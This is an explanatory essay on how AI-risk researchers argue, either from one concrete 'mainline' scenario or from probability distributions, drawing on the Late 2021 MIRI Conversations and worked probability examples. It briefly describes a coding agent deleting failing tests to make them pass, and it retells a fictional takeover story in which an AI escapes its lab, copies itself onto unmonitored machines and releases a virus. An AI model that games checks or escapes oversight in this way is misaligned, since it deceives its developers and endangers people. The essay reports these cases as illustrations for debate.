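# Arguing from one expected scenario or from a probability distribution in debates about AI risk

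## What are the two ways of arguing, and where did the dispute over them surface?

Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how dangerous it is, and some also disagree about how to argue the point. One group tends to make mainline arguments, which start from a single concrete account of how they expect AI development to go, called their "mainline". Others make distributional arguments, in which they assign a probability to each of many possible courses of events and answer questions by summing over all of them.

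Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has spent years on how to make advanced AI behave as intended. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use a story as part of their answer to whether AI development will end badly. As Gioino (2026) retells it in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, an AI escapes its lab, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines, and eventually releases a virus. The story is fiction, and Soares thinks a real escaped AI would probably move faster, but it gives readers one definite sequence of events to picture and criticize.

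A second, hypothetical researcher answers the same question with percentages. She thinks the outcome depends heavily on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. She considers four possible lengths for takeoff and estimates how likely each one is and how likely it is to end badly. The figures here are invented.

| Length of takeoff | How likely she thinks it is | Chance that it ends badly | Product |
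|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| 3 years | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 5 years | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 years | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The last column adds up to 30%, which is her answer. A critic who disagrees has to dispute a number in the table or show that she left out a row.

### The terms

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 100%. The share of flights that arrive late is a measured frequency, but estimates of AI risk are credences, because nobody can rerun the arrival of very powerful AI and count the disasters. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, put the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the following year and 15% over three years. He added that he uses such numbers to state his "subjective beliefs" and to show roughly how big he thinks the problem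 is. He did not claim to have a model that yields precise or stable estimates.

A probability distribution assigns a credence to every alternative under consideration, so that the credences add up to 100%. The second column of the table is one. People often want to boil a distribution down to a single number, and there are three common ways to do it:

- The mode is the single most likely value. Here it is one year, with 40%.
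- The median is the value with half the probability on each side. Here it is three years, because the running total passes 50% in that row.
- The mean is the probability-weighted average: 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 years.

If someone asks this researcher how long she "expects" takeoff to last, she could fairly answer one year, three years or six, though none of the four rows has a six-year takeoff. Even her most likely value has less than half of her credence, which matters when people call a scenario the expected course of events.

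Takeoff was one of the main subjects in dispute, and MIRI's overview of the 2021 debates contrasts two positions on it. Christiano defended the "soft takeoff" view that the technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) essentially already existed, and gave GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as his example. On this view, developers only had to scale it up with more computing power over the coming decades, and its impact would grow gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky defended the "hard takeoff" view that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that its arrival would probably take people by surprise, and that it would very quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

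Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If a company asks a coding agent to get its failing tests to pass and the agent deletes the tests, that is a small alignment failure. Researchers in this debate worry about the same kind of failure in systems too capable for anyone to correct afterwards.

"Doom" is shorthand for human extinction or permanent loss of control because of AI, and "p(doom)" is the probability someone assigns to it. Permanent loss of control could happen without extinction. Christiano's percentages are for "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He wrote that if people permanently lose control of a superintelligence then "most people could die", which is a weaker claim than that everyone would.

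A person can hold a firm view of the endpoint, meaning the final outcome, with only a loose view of the path, meaning the sequence of events that leads there. Gioino reports that Soares compares his confidence to that of someone who sits down to play chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. That player is sure of losing but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate.

### The people

Yudkowsky cofounded MIRI and is the best-known pessimist in the debate. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a question-and-answer session from September 2021, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. The remaining hope was a "miracle", by which he meant that his own model of the problem would turn out to be wrong in some respect. He used the word "mainline" in the same answer. Since nobody could know in advance what the miracle would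 be, he thought the way to get ready for it was probably to aim to "die with more dignity on the mainline".

Soares left Google for MIRI in 2014 and is now its president. His outlook is close to Yudkowsky's. In October 2026 he said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity does not have another decade, though he also said he does not regard the catastrophe as inevitable.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded ARC, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* (2026). He spoke for ARC in the 2021 debates. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit while remaining head of ARC. He used to argue for gradual scaling over decades, but now thinks that AI systems could fully automate AI research in several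 months to several years, and that a rapid "intelligence explosion" might follow.

Rohin Shah, who was a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in 2021 and still is, is more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, he agreed that AI systems which reason their way to high-impact plans are a major danger. But he thought it "non-trivially probable" that partial safety measures would hold for long enough, and also "non-trivially probable" that developers would end up with systems whose goals were good enough without much special effort. He was giving each possibility a meaningful share of the probability, without saying how large.

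Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, was the first to debate Yudkowsky in the series. He expected specialised AI to outdo humans at many kinds of scientific research, and he was optimistic about training systems with human feedback on bounded tasks. He was not confident that any particular method would solve alignment, and he described himself as having wide uncertainty about how hard the problem would be.

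### The conversations of late 2021

These five people and several others took part in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of thirteen posts about AGI. Twelve are chatroom logs, and one is an essay by Yudkowsky written as a fictional dialogue. The others included Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jaan Tallinn. *2021 MIRI Conversations*, the index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists Rob Bensinger as the editor of the series.

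MIRI's overview calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The chats ran from 5 September to 27 November 2021 and fall into three parts. In the first, mostly Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss how hard alignment is and whether a powerful AI could do anything useful enough to avert disaster without being lethal itself. In the second, mostly Christiano and Yudkowsky discuss takeoff. The third has a wider mix of participants and ends with a discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky in November. The transcripts were published between November 2021 and 28 February 2022, when the discussion with Shah came out.

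The difference appears in the first ten minutes of the first chat. Ngo said he had broad uncertainty about how difficult the problem was, and that the evidence of the previous decade made him somewhat more hopeful. Yudkowsky replied with a sequence of events. He said that once AGI arrives, there will be, in the best case, between three months and two years in which only a few groups have it. In that time, one of those groups must use its AGI to do something drastic enough to stop everyone else's from destroying the world, without killing everyone in the process. Ngo could question any step of that account, while his own statement about a range of difficulty gave Yudkowsky much less to question.

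He complained about this two months later, in the log with Shah. He argued that people who are optimistic about AGI keep their descriptions abstract, and that this sustains their optimism because a plan's faults become much more obvious once someone sketches it concretely. He acknowledged that he might be seeing a wider decline in giving concrete examples.

### Vaniver's question

After the last log was published, the organisers opened a public question session on LessWrong. Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah had all expressed interest in taking questions, and the discussion page of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* listed Wednesday 2 March 2022 as the most likely day for answers. In the session, the commenter Vaniver asked about how the arguments were made.

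Vaniver wrote that when he read Yudkowsky, he often sensed a coherent worldview with deep connections, meant to explain everything at once. Other participants seemed to him to work in a narrower segment of their own models, and they often produced sentences that were "not absurd" rather than sentences "on their mainline". He suspected that they were checking each sentence for obvious faults, while Yudkowsky was drawing his from a "complete mental universe".

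Vaniver was thinking of an earlier exchange in which Yudkowsky was gloomy about how governments would handle AI. Ngo had suggested ways politics might go better, such as strong forces opposed to technological progress. Vaniver thought the suggestion reasonable in itself, but it seemed to him that Ngo was offering optimism to offset Yudkowsky's pessimism, without trying to say what Ngo himself expected to happen. Yudkowsky had replied by contrasting the sentences in books of political history with those people write when they imagine how future politics could succeed, and then the subject changed. Ngo may not have seen his own remarks the way Vaniver did.

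Vaniver offered three possible explanations for the difference. It might come from articulation or culture, with everyone having a complete picture but Yudkowsky being better at showing his, or more eager to. People might really think differently. Or the difference might be an illusion, and Yudkowsky might use narrow models like everyone else but be more confident that they apply broadly. Vaniver said that he too produces sentences off his mainline when he wants something other than an accurate prediction, and that his own picture of the world felt less coherent than Yudkowsky's seemed.

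The two ways of arguing differ in degree, so people don't divide neatly into two camps. Nobody can put a probability on a path without picturing it at least roughly, and hardly anyone who tells a story about the future thinks that every detail will come true. The researcher with the table could describe her one-year takeoff in vivid detail and still give some probability to the other three rows.

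Participants mix the two styles. Soares coauthored the story of the escaped AI and also gives a probability for the coming decade. Christiano, on the other side of the dispute, does the same. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and also set out a concrete scenario. Interviewers ask for both. In *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, Shapira asks his guest, the founder of an AI company, for his p(doom) and some forty minutes later for his "mainline doom scenario".

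Christiano and Shah both replied to Vaniver, saying that they answered from distributions. But a few replies later in the same *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread, Shah granted that at some points in his talk with Yudkowsky he had been "talking on my mainline", if "mainline" meant only the most likely of the scenarios he had in mind.

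## What does someone claim by stating a mainline?

Suppose a speaker says, "On my mainline, one company builds superhuman AI well before anyone else, governments stay out of it, and the company loses control of the AI." She might be predicting these events, describing the most likely of many stories, or giving one illustration of a general rule, and a critic would need a different rebuttal for each. People arguing about the word in the question session for the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* gave it at least five meanings. Vaniver, who raised the subject, said he had picked up the word from Yudkowsky and was guessing at the reasoning behind it.

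### A confident forecast

Shah tried to infer what other people mean by a mainline. He understood it as a "low-entropy" view of the future, in which a person puts most of her probability on a few outcomes. She can answer very different questions about that future, her answers are correlated, and she gives each a probability above 50%. Shah thought this was such a bad way to reason that he suspected he had misunderstood. He accepted that some questions have a mainline answer, such as whether the pavement will be wet if it rains, but he saw no reason why something as uncertain as the future of AI should always have one.

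The example sentence contains three claims: that one company gets far ahead, that governments stay out, and that the company loses control. If the speaker gives each claim a 70% chance and the claims are independent, the chance that all three come true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 70%. So a speaker who is confident in each claim may still think the whole sentence is more likely false than true.

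On this reading, most of her answers should turn out right, and it counts against her view if most turn out wrong. But correlated answers tend to fail together, so ten wrong answers may all come from one bad assumption. Before the events happen, a critic can pick one answer and argue that its probability is below 50%.

### The leading hypothesis

Vaniver's own definition is less demanding. He would call something his mainline if it had "plurality weight", meaning more weight than any other hypothesis he was considering. A scenario with a 35% probability would qualify if no other had more than 25%. So a speaker can consistently state a mainline and believe that something else will probably happen.

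He took the idea from particle filtering, a method that engineers use to track things they can't observe directly, such as the position of a robot inside a building. Each "particle" is one complete guess about the situation. The method goes like this:

1. Write down some detailed hypotheses and give each one a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
2. When evidence comes in, ask how likely that evidence would be if each hypothesis were true.
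3. Multiply each weight by that likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100% again.
4. Drop any hypothesis whose weight has become negligible, and split any that turns out to cover importantly different cases.

An engineer's computer may keep thousands of particles, but Vaniver said he normally keeps two to five in his head. The following example shows one round with three hypotheses and invented numbers, prompted by the news that two rival companies have released equally strong models in the same month.

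| Hypothesis | Weight before | Chance of this news if it is true | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company pulls far ahead | 45% | 20% | 9% | 25% |
| Several companies advance together | 35% | 60% | 21% | 58% |
| Progress stalls for a decade | 20% | 30% | 6% | 17% |

The products add up to 36%, and dividing each by 36% gives the last column. One piece of news has moved the speaker's mainline from the first row to the second. She doesn't have to admit a mistake, because she never thought the first row was more likely than not.

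For the same reason, a critic can't refute this kind of mainline just by waiting for something else to happen. He has to show that another hypothesis deserves more weight, or that she left an important one off her list. Over many forecasts, he could also check whether her 45% hypotheses come true about 45% of the time, but superhuman AI can arrive for the first time only once.

Another difficulty is that the most probable scenario depends on how the speaker divides up the possibilities. Suppose that at the start she had split her first hypothesis in two, with an American company ahead at 25% and a Chinese company ahead at 20%. Her mainline would then have been that several companies advance together, at 35%, even though her beliefs were the same.

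A participant in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread who broadly defended mainlines argued that someone evenly split between two options can keep two mainlines and think hard about both. But someone who sees ten very different futures, each at about 10%, may find it hard to pick one. She would have to group the scenarios by deciding which similarities matter, and those choices would feel arbitrary. The participant also thought that people whose views change from day to day because they are learning quickly might do better not to rush into telling a mainline story.

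Shah was comfortable with Vaniver's definition. He said that nearly everywhere he had talked about possible worlds in the debates, rather than technical points, he had been describing one of his "top 10 particles". Each such scenario was therefore among the likelier ones he had in mind, but a listener can't tell whether he gave it a 30% or a 3% chance.

### A plan that will not survive contact with events

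Vaniver compared a mainline to a startup founder's plan. It helps the founder to have a plan in which the startup succeeds, even if she thinks there is almost no chance that events will go exactly that way. He wondered whether Yudkowsky used "mainline" in the same sense, to mean a prediction that has almost no chance of coming true in full but is vastly more likely than any other prediction that needs as many things to go a particular way.

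A mainline can be the most likely sequence of its length and still almost certainly be wrong. Suppose a story has twenty steps, and each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before and a 20% chance of going some other specific way. The full story has about a 1% chance of happening. A story that departs from it at one step is a quarter as likely, and one that departs at ten steps is about a million times less likely.

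She expected some departures from the plan, so they don't refute her. A better criticism would identify a step that couldn't follow from the previous one, or offer an equally detailed story that is more likely. Comparing her twenty-step story with a vague alternative such as "somebody sorts it out" would be unfair, because the vague alternative covers thousands of stories and its probability is their combined total.

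### A worked example

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described a use for mainlines that has little to do with how likely they are. He started from mathematics. Someone building a model of a system writes down the conditions she expects it to satisfy, such as conservation of energy. Before proving anything from those conditions, she should look for one system that meets all of them, because finding one shows that the conditions don't contradict each other.

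Another commenter, habryka, added a passage in which the physicist Richard Feynman describes doing this while mathematicians explained theorems to him. As they listed the conditions, he imagined an object and changed it to fit each one, so a ball might change colour and then grow hair. If the theorem did not hold for the object, he told them it was false.

Wentworth applied the same check to uncertain beliefs. The speaker in the example might think that leads among AI companies tend to grow, governments tend to react late, and developers tend to lose control of systems much smarter than they are. Her story shows that all three can happen together. Wentworth was explicit that this doesn't make the story likely, or even make it likely that all three will happen together.

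Writing the example out also shows which details her beliefs require and which they leave open. She may find that her story only works if the company hides its progress from its own government for a year. If that seems unrealistic to her, she has found a problem with her assumptions, and Wentworth expected most problems to turn up this way. A critic can challenge the story in the same way. If a large lead would alarm a government, then two of the things she expects conflict, and changing other details of the story won't resolve that.

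Shah objected to the name, since Vaniver seemed to think that a person has only one mainline at a time, which would be an odd restriction on a technique for making up examples. Wentworth answered that tracking a mainline is one way of using the technique, and that the technique's usefulness is the main reason to track one. Shah agreed that the technique was very useful and said that, if this was what people meant, he had been doing it all along, for instance when he discussed aligning AI systems by having them debate each other in natural language. Yudkowsky had wanted something concrete, so Shah described a "stupidly inefficient" version. It would be a complete misunderstanding to read that description as his forecast, because he would not expect to see such a version in the real world.

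Later in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread, Soares asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a story of roughly this type in which things go well. It was to be "full of implausibly concrete details" but belong to some fairly large cluster of outcomes that they found plausible. He conceded in advance that the details would be wrong. Because the cluster had to be plausible, he was asking for a little more than a consistent story, but much less than a prediction.

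### A regularity that holds across many worlds

Christiano's interpretation, which he called a bit of a guess, was that Yudkowsky holds strong views about regularities, patterns that should appear in almost every possible future. On this reading, Yudkowsky's mainline is a collection of worlds that are each improbable in their details, and he is confident only about what they have in common.

This would explain why some of the arguments kept returning to the same points. Suppose an optimist describes a future in which three companies share the lead, inspectors visit their data centres, and the AI systems defer to their overseers. Yudkowsky calls the deference improbable because it breaks a regularity he believes in. The optimist takes him to mean only that one detail of her story is unlikely. She replies that every detail of every story is unlikely, which is true, but neither of them has addressed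 whether the regularity exists. Christiano didn't think asking people to "just talk about your mainline" would settle such disputes, because both sides would only describe more individually improbable worlds.

Vaniver thought this was likely right, and suggested how a person could be so confident about one part of the future and so vague about the rest. It is very easy to predict that the number of apples sold will equal the number bought, but much harder to predict their price. Someone who tracks only the first kind of quantity will have a picture of the future with few uncertainties, and it will feel natural to call that picture a mainline.

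In the example, the regularity might be that whoever builds superhuman AI loses control of it. The speaker thinks this is very likely but has no strong opinion about how many companies are involved. To refute her, a critic needs a case where the regularity fails or an argument that it rests on a mistake. Showing that her particular story is far-fetched doesn't count against the regularity.

### One outcome, judged five ways

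Suppose two companies build superhuman AI in the same month, governments step in at once, and both companies lose control anyway. The speaker got two of her three claims wrong. How much those errors count against her depends on what she meant.

| What she meant by "mainline" | What she was claiming | What the outcome does to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Confident forecast | Each of the three claims is more likely true than false | Counts against her: most of her answers were wrong |
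| Leading hypothesis | No other story on her list is as likely | Counts against her weakly: a story with less than half the weight usually fails |
| Plan | The exact story is very unlikely, but beats others of equal detail | Almost nothing: she expected departures |
| Worked example | The things she expects can all be true together | Nothing: the claim was about consistency |
| Regularity | Whoever builds superhuman AI loses control of it | Supports her |

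If the story instead ends with both companies keeping control of their systems for good, the regularity is false and the confident forecast is wrong on all three counts. This ending still doesn't refute the worked example, because she never said that the events would happen.

A speaker can abuse this, perhaps without noticing, by presenting her story as a forecast and then calling it an illustration once somebody finds a flaw in it. A listener can guard against this by asking her roughly how likely the story is and what she would have to see before she gave it up. The listener can usually tell from her answers which of the five claims she is making.

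### Is the endpoint easier to predict than the path?

If a mainline is a regularity, then a speaker can be sure of the endpoint and unsure of the path, like Soares's chess player facing Carlsen. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim about AI in *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They write that an endpoint is predictable when almost all pathways share it, but that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong. They chose a near-term setting for their story largely because it was easier to write, and they list other ways such a story could begin. AI progress might stall for years until researchers find a better algorithm, or it might continue gradually without a breakthrough, while people patch each problem as it appears, until the AI systems can push humanity aside. They think these paths end in the same place. This is consistent with each path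 being unlikely, since the probabilities of many unlikely paths can add up to a likely endpoint.

A person who believes this has a reason to decline many questions. Her argument is about what all the paths have in common, so it doesn't help her predict which company will lead next year or how quickly AI will improve at mathematics. Yudkowsky has likewise warned that his sketch of takeoff is not the linchpin of his view. Vaniver explained that his own hypotheses specify some variables and leave others open, because specifying everything would give him too many hypotheses to track. Three variables with three possible values each make 27 combinations, and six make 729. When someone asks about a variable he left open, he is inclined to say that the future is hard to predict.

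Christiano was unimpressed by that answer. In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread he said that his own picture of the world let him give probabilistic answers to a much broader set of questions than Yudkowsky's did, "rather than bailing". His remark reflects a serious objection. If a view makes no distinctive predictions before the endpoint, nobody can test it before then, and if the endpoint is extinction, nobody will be alive to check the result. Before the endpoint, nobody could tell from a person's answers whether they had found a real regularity or imagined one.

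The supplement doesn't remove this difficulty. The dispute is over whether almost all pathways share an endpoint, and a story that follows one pathway can't establish that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same. They think ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, and they rest their case on the arguments in the first part of the book. They also invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed stories, and report that the optimistic ones tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. But if people who already believe in a shared endpoint wrote a hundred stories, all of them would end there. If those people also decide which hopeful stories are realistic, the exercise mostly reflects what they already thought.

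Ngo raised a historical case that partly tests the method. Replying to Yudkowsky's remark about books of political history, he said that books written on Yudkowsky's principles would also leave out "and then we survived the cold war", which did happen. Someone in the 1930s with firm views about how nations behave could have called nuclear war an easy prediction. Vaniver guessed that a 1930s Yudkowsky would have given nuclear weapons a 3–30% chance of turning out all right, and that the present one would give AGI a 0.03–3% chance. On those figures, surviving the Cold War was a surprise, but not a big enough one to discredit the method. Vaniver said he would like to hear Yudkowsky's own view.

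I don't think the objection shows that endpoint claims are empty.

A regularity strong enough to determine how AI development ends should have observable effects earlier, and a speaker who relies on one can say what they are. If she thinks that training produces systems with aims their developers didn't choose, she can say what she would expect to find in current systems and what finding would lower her confidence. If she calls the path to the outcome unpredictable, she can't count each surprise along the way as evidence for her view.

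Which side tells concrete stories and which side hedges can vary with the question. Ngo noted in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread that the roles seemed to reverse when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast progress in machine learning over the next decade. Vaniver thought the two situations were similar but distinct, since Yudkowsky often seemed to be saying he had no special knowledge of the near term. But Vaniver agreed that Christiano was willing to be specific on those questions and Yudkowsky was not.

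## What does someone claim by giving a distribution, and can a person really reason that way?

In the ideal version of the method that Shah and Christiano described to Vaniver, each entry in a forecaster's distribution is a whole possible world. An event's probability is then the total weight of the worlds where it happens.

Here is a small example with invented weights. The forecaster considers three yes-or-no questions about the first superhuman AI, which makes eight possible worlds.

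| Does one company get far ahead? | Do governments act early? | Do developers keep control? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | No | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| No | Yes | No | 5% |
| No | No | Yes | 15% |
| No | No | No | 15% |

Developers keep control in four of these worlds, whose weights add up to 55%. The worlds where governments act early add up to 40%. The table also gives the probability of combinations, such as 30% for governments acting early and developers keeping control. So if governments act early, the chance that developers keep control is 30/40, or 75%, and if they don't, it is 25/60, or about 42%. Her two most likely worlds differ on all three questions, and each has a weight of only 20%, so she would struggle to name a mainline.

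In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread, Shah explained that he says "maybe X happens", or that X is "not absurd", when his distribution gives X a non-trivial probability. Vaniver had suspected that such sentences passed only shallow checks. Shah replied that they came from his complete picture of the future, and that he has no further rule for turning a 5% possibility into 0%. Still, a listener learns very little from "maybe governments act early", since it could mean a probability of 10% or 60%.

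A critic can dispute one of the forecaster's probabilities, name a scenario she left out, or show that two of her probabilities are inconsistent. If she gave 40% to governments acting early and 45% to both governments acting early and developers keeping control, she would contradict herself, because a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts.

### What Shah and Christiano do in practice

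Nobody can fill in such a table for the real future, since just twenty yes-or-no questions make more than a million possible worlds. Shah guessed that the unspoken complaint against him was that the sum is far too complicated for a "puny human brain", so when he says 30% he must be looking at one surface feature and picking a number that sounds modest. He agreed that he doesn't carry out the full sum, but said that he tries to approximate it and didn't see why keeping one world and dropping the rest would be a better approximation.

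He later sketched how this might work, warning that he was imagining the process in hindsight and that the sketch was therefore false:

1. He has a set of questions about the future, such as how many organisations have a shot at building AGI at a given time, and a probability for each possible answer.
2. Choosing answers to some of them gives him an incomplete possible world.
3. When a new question comes up, he reasons from the answers he has chosen to an answer for the new one.

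If he needs the chance of two features together and has no time to study how they interact, he multiplies their separate probabilities, as if they were independent. In the table above, this gives 40% × 55% = 22% for early government action with developers keeping control, while the forecaster's own weights give 30%. With more time, he can ask how compatible the two features are, or add detail to an incomplete world and look for contradictions. He can also rephrase his questions so that the answers depend less on each other. For instance, almost any measure of the world "in 2040" depends on when AGI arrives, so he might instead ask about the same measure five years before the critical period.

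Christiano compared his thinking to drawing random samples. He imagines several futures, and if he notices an inconsistency, he draws a new set with it in mind. If he drew ten futures and developers kept control in six, he would put the probability that they keep control at about 60%. Ten samples give a rough estimate and can easily miss rare events. An event with a 5% probability would be absent from all ten about 60% of the time.

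His samples are also incomplete, because he can't flesh out a whole future. He builds intuitions about which sketches he could flesh out given enough time, and only periodically tests those intuitions by trying. Often he goes further and just talks about how the surface features relate to each other.

Vaniver thought that everyone faces a choice because nobody can do the full calculation. A person can keep many separate distributions, which are easy to adjust when news arrives but may not describe any possible world, or a few worlds that she has worked out properly, which are harder to adjust. He said he mixes the two.

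### Can a hopeful world be an impossible one?

Soares accepted that a person can keep several scenarios in mind and speak about them in probabilities. He objected to breaking hypotheses down into properties in order to cover many at once, because people who do this may lose track of which properties are incompatible. He compared them to someone who claims to be imagining a number that is both even and odd. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't help her, because she needs one number with both properties.

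An optimist about AI might picture one future where people can safely supervise AI systems because the systems are not much smarter than humans, and another where AI systems cure most diseases because they are far smarter than any human scientist. Each may be possible, but if she expects both safe supervision and the cures, she should describe a single world that contains both. Soares thought that almost nobody visibly tries to do this for hopeful AGI scenarios. Yudkowsky draws on the same worry in his broader thesis that optimism about AGI depends on abstraction.

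Vaniver admitted to making this mistake himself. Arrow's impossibility theorem states that when voters rank three or more options, no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. For a while Vaniver didn't believe it, because he could imagine a rule that met each condition and he combined the conditions freely in his head. He changed his mind when a comment made him try to write out a whole rule that met all of them, and he couldn't.

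### Even, odd and divisible by four

Shah accepted that combining features freely can produce impossible worlds, but he denied that this makes forecasts too optimistic in general. He and Vaniver tested the point with the example of picking a whole number at random, estimating the chance of each property separately, and multiplying those chances.

| Properties | Separate chances | Product | True chance of both |
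|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd | 50%, 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Odd and divisible by 3 | 50%, 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Even and divisible by 4 | 50%, 25% | 12.5% | 25% |

Vaniver supplied the first pair, for which multiplying the probabilities gives a positive chance to numbers that can't exist. Shah replied with the last pair. Every number divisible by 4 is even, so multiplying counts the evenness requirement twice. In the middle row, multiplying gives the right answer because knowing that a number is odd doesn't change the chance that it is divisible by 3.

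The product is therefore too high if having one feature makes the other less likely, and too low if it makes the other more likely. Shah said that before looking at the features in question, he had no reason to expect errors in one direction more than the other. He did not claim that the errors cancel out on average, since nobody has a list of all the features in the world from which to take an average.

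Vaniver still thought there was an asymmetry, because an extra condition can never enlarge the set of solutions and can at best be superfluous. That is true, but the product of the probabilities already shrinks with every condition. For two features at 50% each, the true chance of both can be anything from 0% to 50%, and the product, 25%, is in the middle. For ten features at 50% each, the range is still 0% to 50%, but the product is about 0.1%. With a long list like this, multiplying can overestimate the true chance by at most about 0.1 percentage points but underestimate it by almost 50.

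### Searching for something that works

Even an error of a tenth of a percentage point can matter when people search, which was Vaniver's main interest. An engineer looks through many designs for any that works, rather than testing one picked at random.

In the earlier example of even and odd numbers, the chance of finding a number that is both is 0%. But someone who believes that each number has a 25% chance of being both would put her chance of finding at least one among four numbers at 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, and among twenty at more than 99%.

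Suppose researchers have ten proposals for aligning AI, each with a 10% chance of working. If the proposals fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The general formula for *n* proposals that each have a chance *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| How the proposals are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 65% |
| They all need one condition that has a 20% chance of holding, and if it holds each has an independent 50% chance | 20% |
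| They all work or all fail | 10% |

Each proposal has a 10% chance in every row, so a person can't tell which row she is in by looking at the proposals one at a time. If all ten share one flaw, writing an eleventh with the same flaw doesn't help. The formula can also mislead a pessimist who lists ten routes to disaster that all depend on one assumption.

Shah agreed that anyone who used the formula like this would make systematic errors, but said he didn't reason that way. When he thinks a feature of the world has a 10% chance of being real, he doesn't conclude that ten schemes that all rely on it have solved the problem.

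Searching for the best option causes a second problem, even for someone whose estimates are right on average. Suppose an engineer rates four designs, each of which really has a 20% chance of working. She rates two at 30% because she overlooks a conflict between their features, and the other two at 10% because she overlooks that their features help each other. Her ratings correctly average 20%, but she will build one of the designs she rated at 30% and be too optimistic about it. A design with a hidden conflict is more likely to be chosen because it appears to offer two benefits that really have to be traded against each other.

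### Cultured meat

Vaniver's real-world example was cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks called bioreactors. He cited an analysis that, as he read it, found this kind of conflict in the industry's plans. Bigger bioreactors do better on some criteria and smaller ones on others, but the projections assumed large gains on all of them at once.

The engineering literature broadly supports this. Humbird (2021), in *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat*, estimated the cost of tanks of various sizes and how densely animal cells could grow in them. The cost figures below are his installed costs divided by volume, and the densities are for cells with a better metabolism than ordinary ones.

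| Tank | Cost per cubic metre | Highest cell density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cubic metres, with continuous filtering | $428,000 | 195 grams per litre |
| 20 cubic metres, without filtering | $75,000 | 110 grams per litre |
| 200 cubic metres, without filtering | $34,000 | Less than 110 grams per litre |

Continuous filtering removes the waste that slows growth, but the largest available filters can serve only about two cubic metres. In tanks above 20 cubic metres, carbon dioxide builds up. Bubbling more gas through the tank would remove it, but hard bubbling can kill animal cells because they have no rigid wall. A planner who assumed the top row's density at the bottom row's cost would be assuming a tank that nobody knows how to build.

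This conflict is milder than the one between even and odd, because an engineer can choose a compromise and calculate its cost. According to The Counter's *Lab-grown meat is supposed to be inevitable* (2021), Humbird's fuller analysis put production at about $17 a pound with large tanks and more than $23 with small filtered ones. The Good Food Institute, an advocacy group, had published a projection in which the cost fell from more than $10,000 a pound to about $2.50 within nine years. Tank size explains only part of the gap, because Humbird also found that the nutrients and sterile facilities would cost too much.

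An apparent conflict can also disappear when someone finds a different design. Vaniver gave the example of zeolites, porous minerals with a huge surface area in a tiny volume. Someone who assumed that a large surface needs a large object would have ruled them out. He thought bioreactors allowed no such solution, because both sets of criteria depend on volume. GFI's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* called the analysis thorough but objected that it covers only stirred tanks, though cells can be grown in other ways. Asterisk's *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?* accepts that the obstacles are real and argues that decades of work and hundreds of billions of dollars could overcome many of them. A recent review, *Stem Cells for Cultured Meat*, still lists oxygen supply, damage from stirring, uneven mixing and waste among the problems that appear as tanks get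 larger.

So the case is good evidence that a plan can look feasible on each criterion separately but fail to meet all of them at once, and weaker evidence that cultured meat can't work. Shah conceded that his method would be too optimistic about any unknown conflicts between features, but pointed out that Vaniver had chosen an example where the features were known to conflict.

### OpenAI Five

Shah's counterexample was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base over about 45 minutes, and neither team can see most of the map. Shah listed what a winning system would seem to need: planning at several levels, inferring hidden information, coordinating with teammates, understanding cause and effect, and coping with an enormous number of possible actions. A standard algorithm with two familiar aids did all of this,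 though Shah said everyone had looked at the list and thought it highly improbable that one algorithm would.

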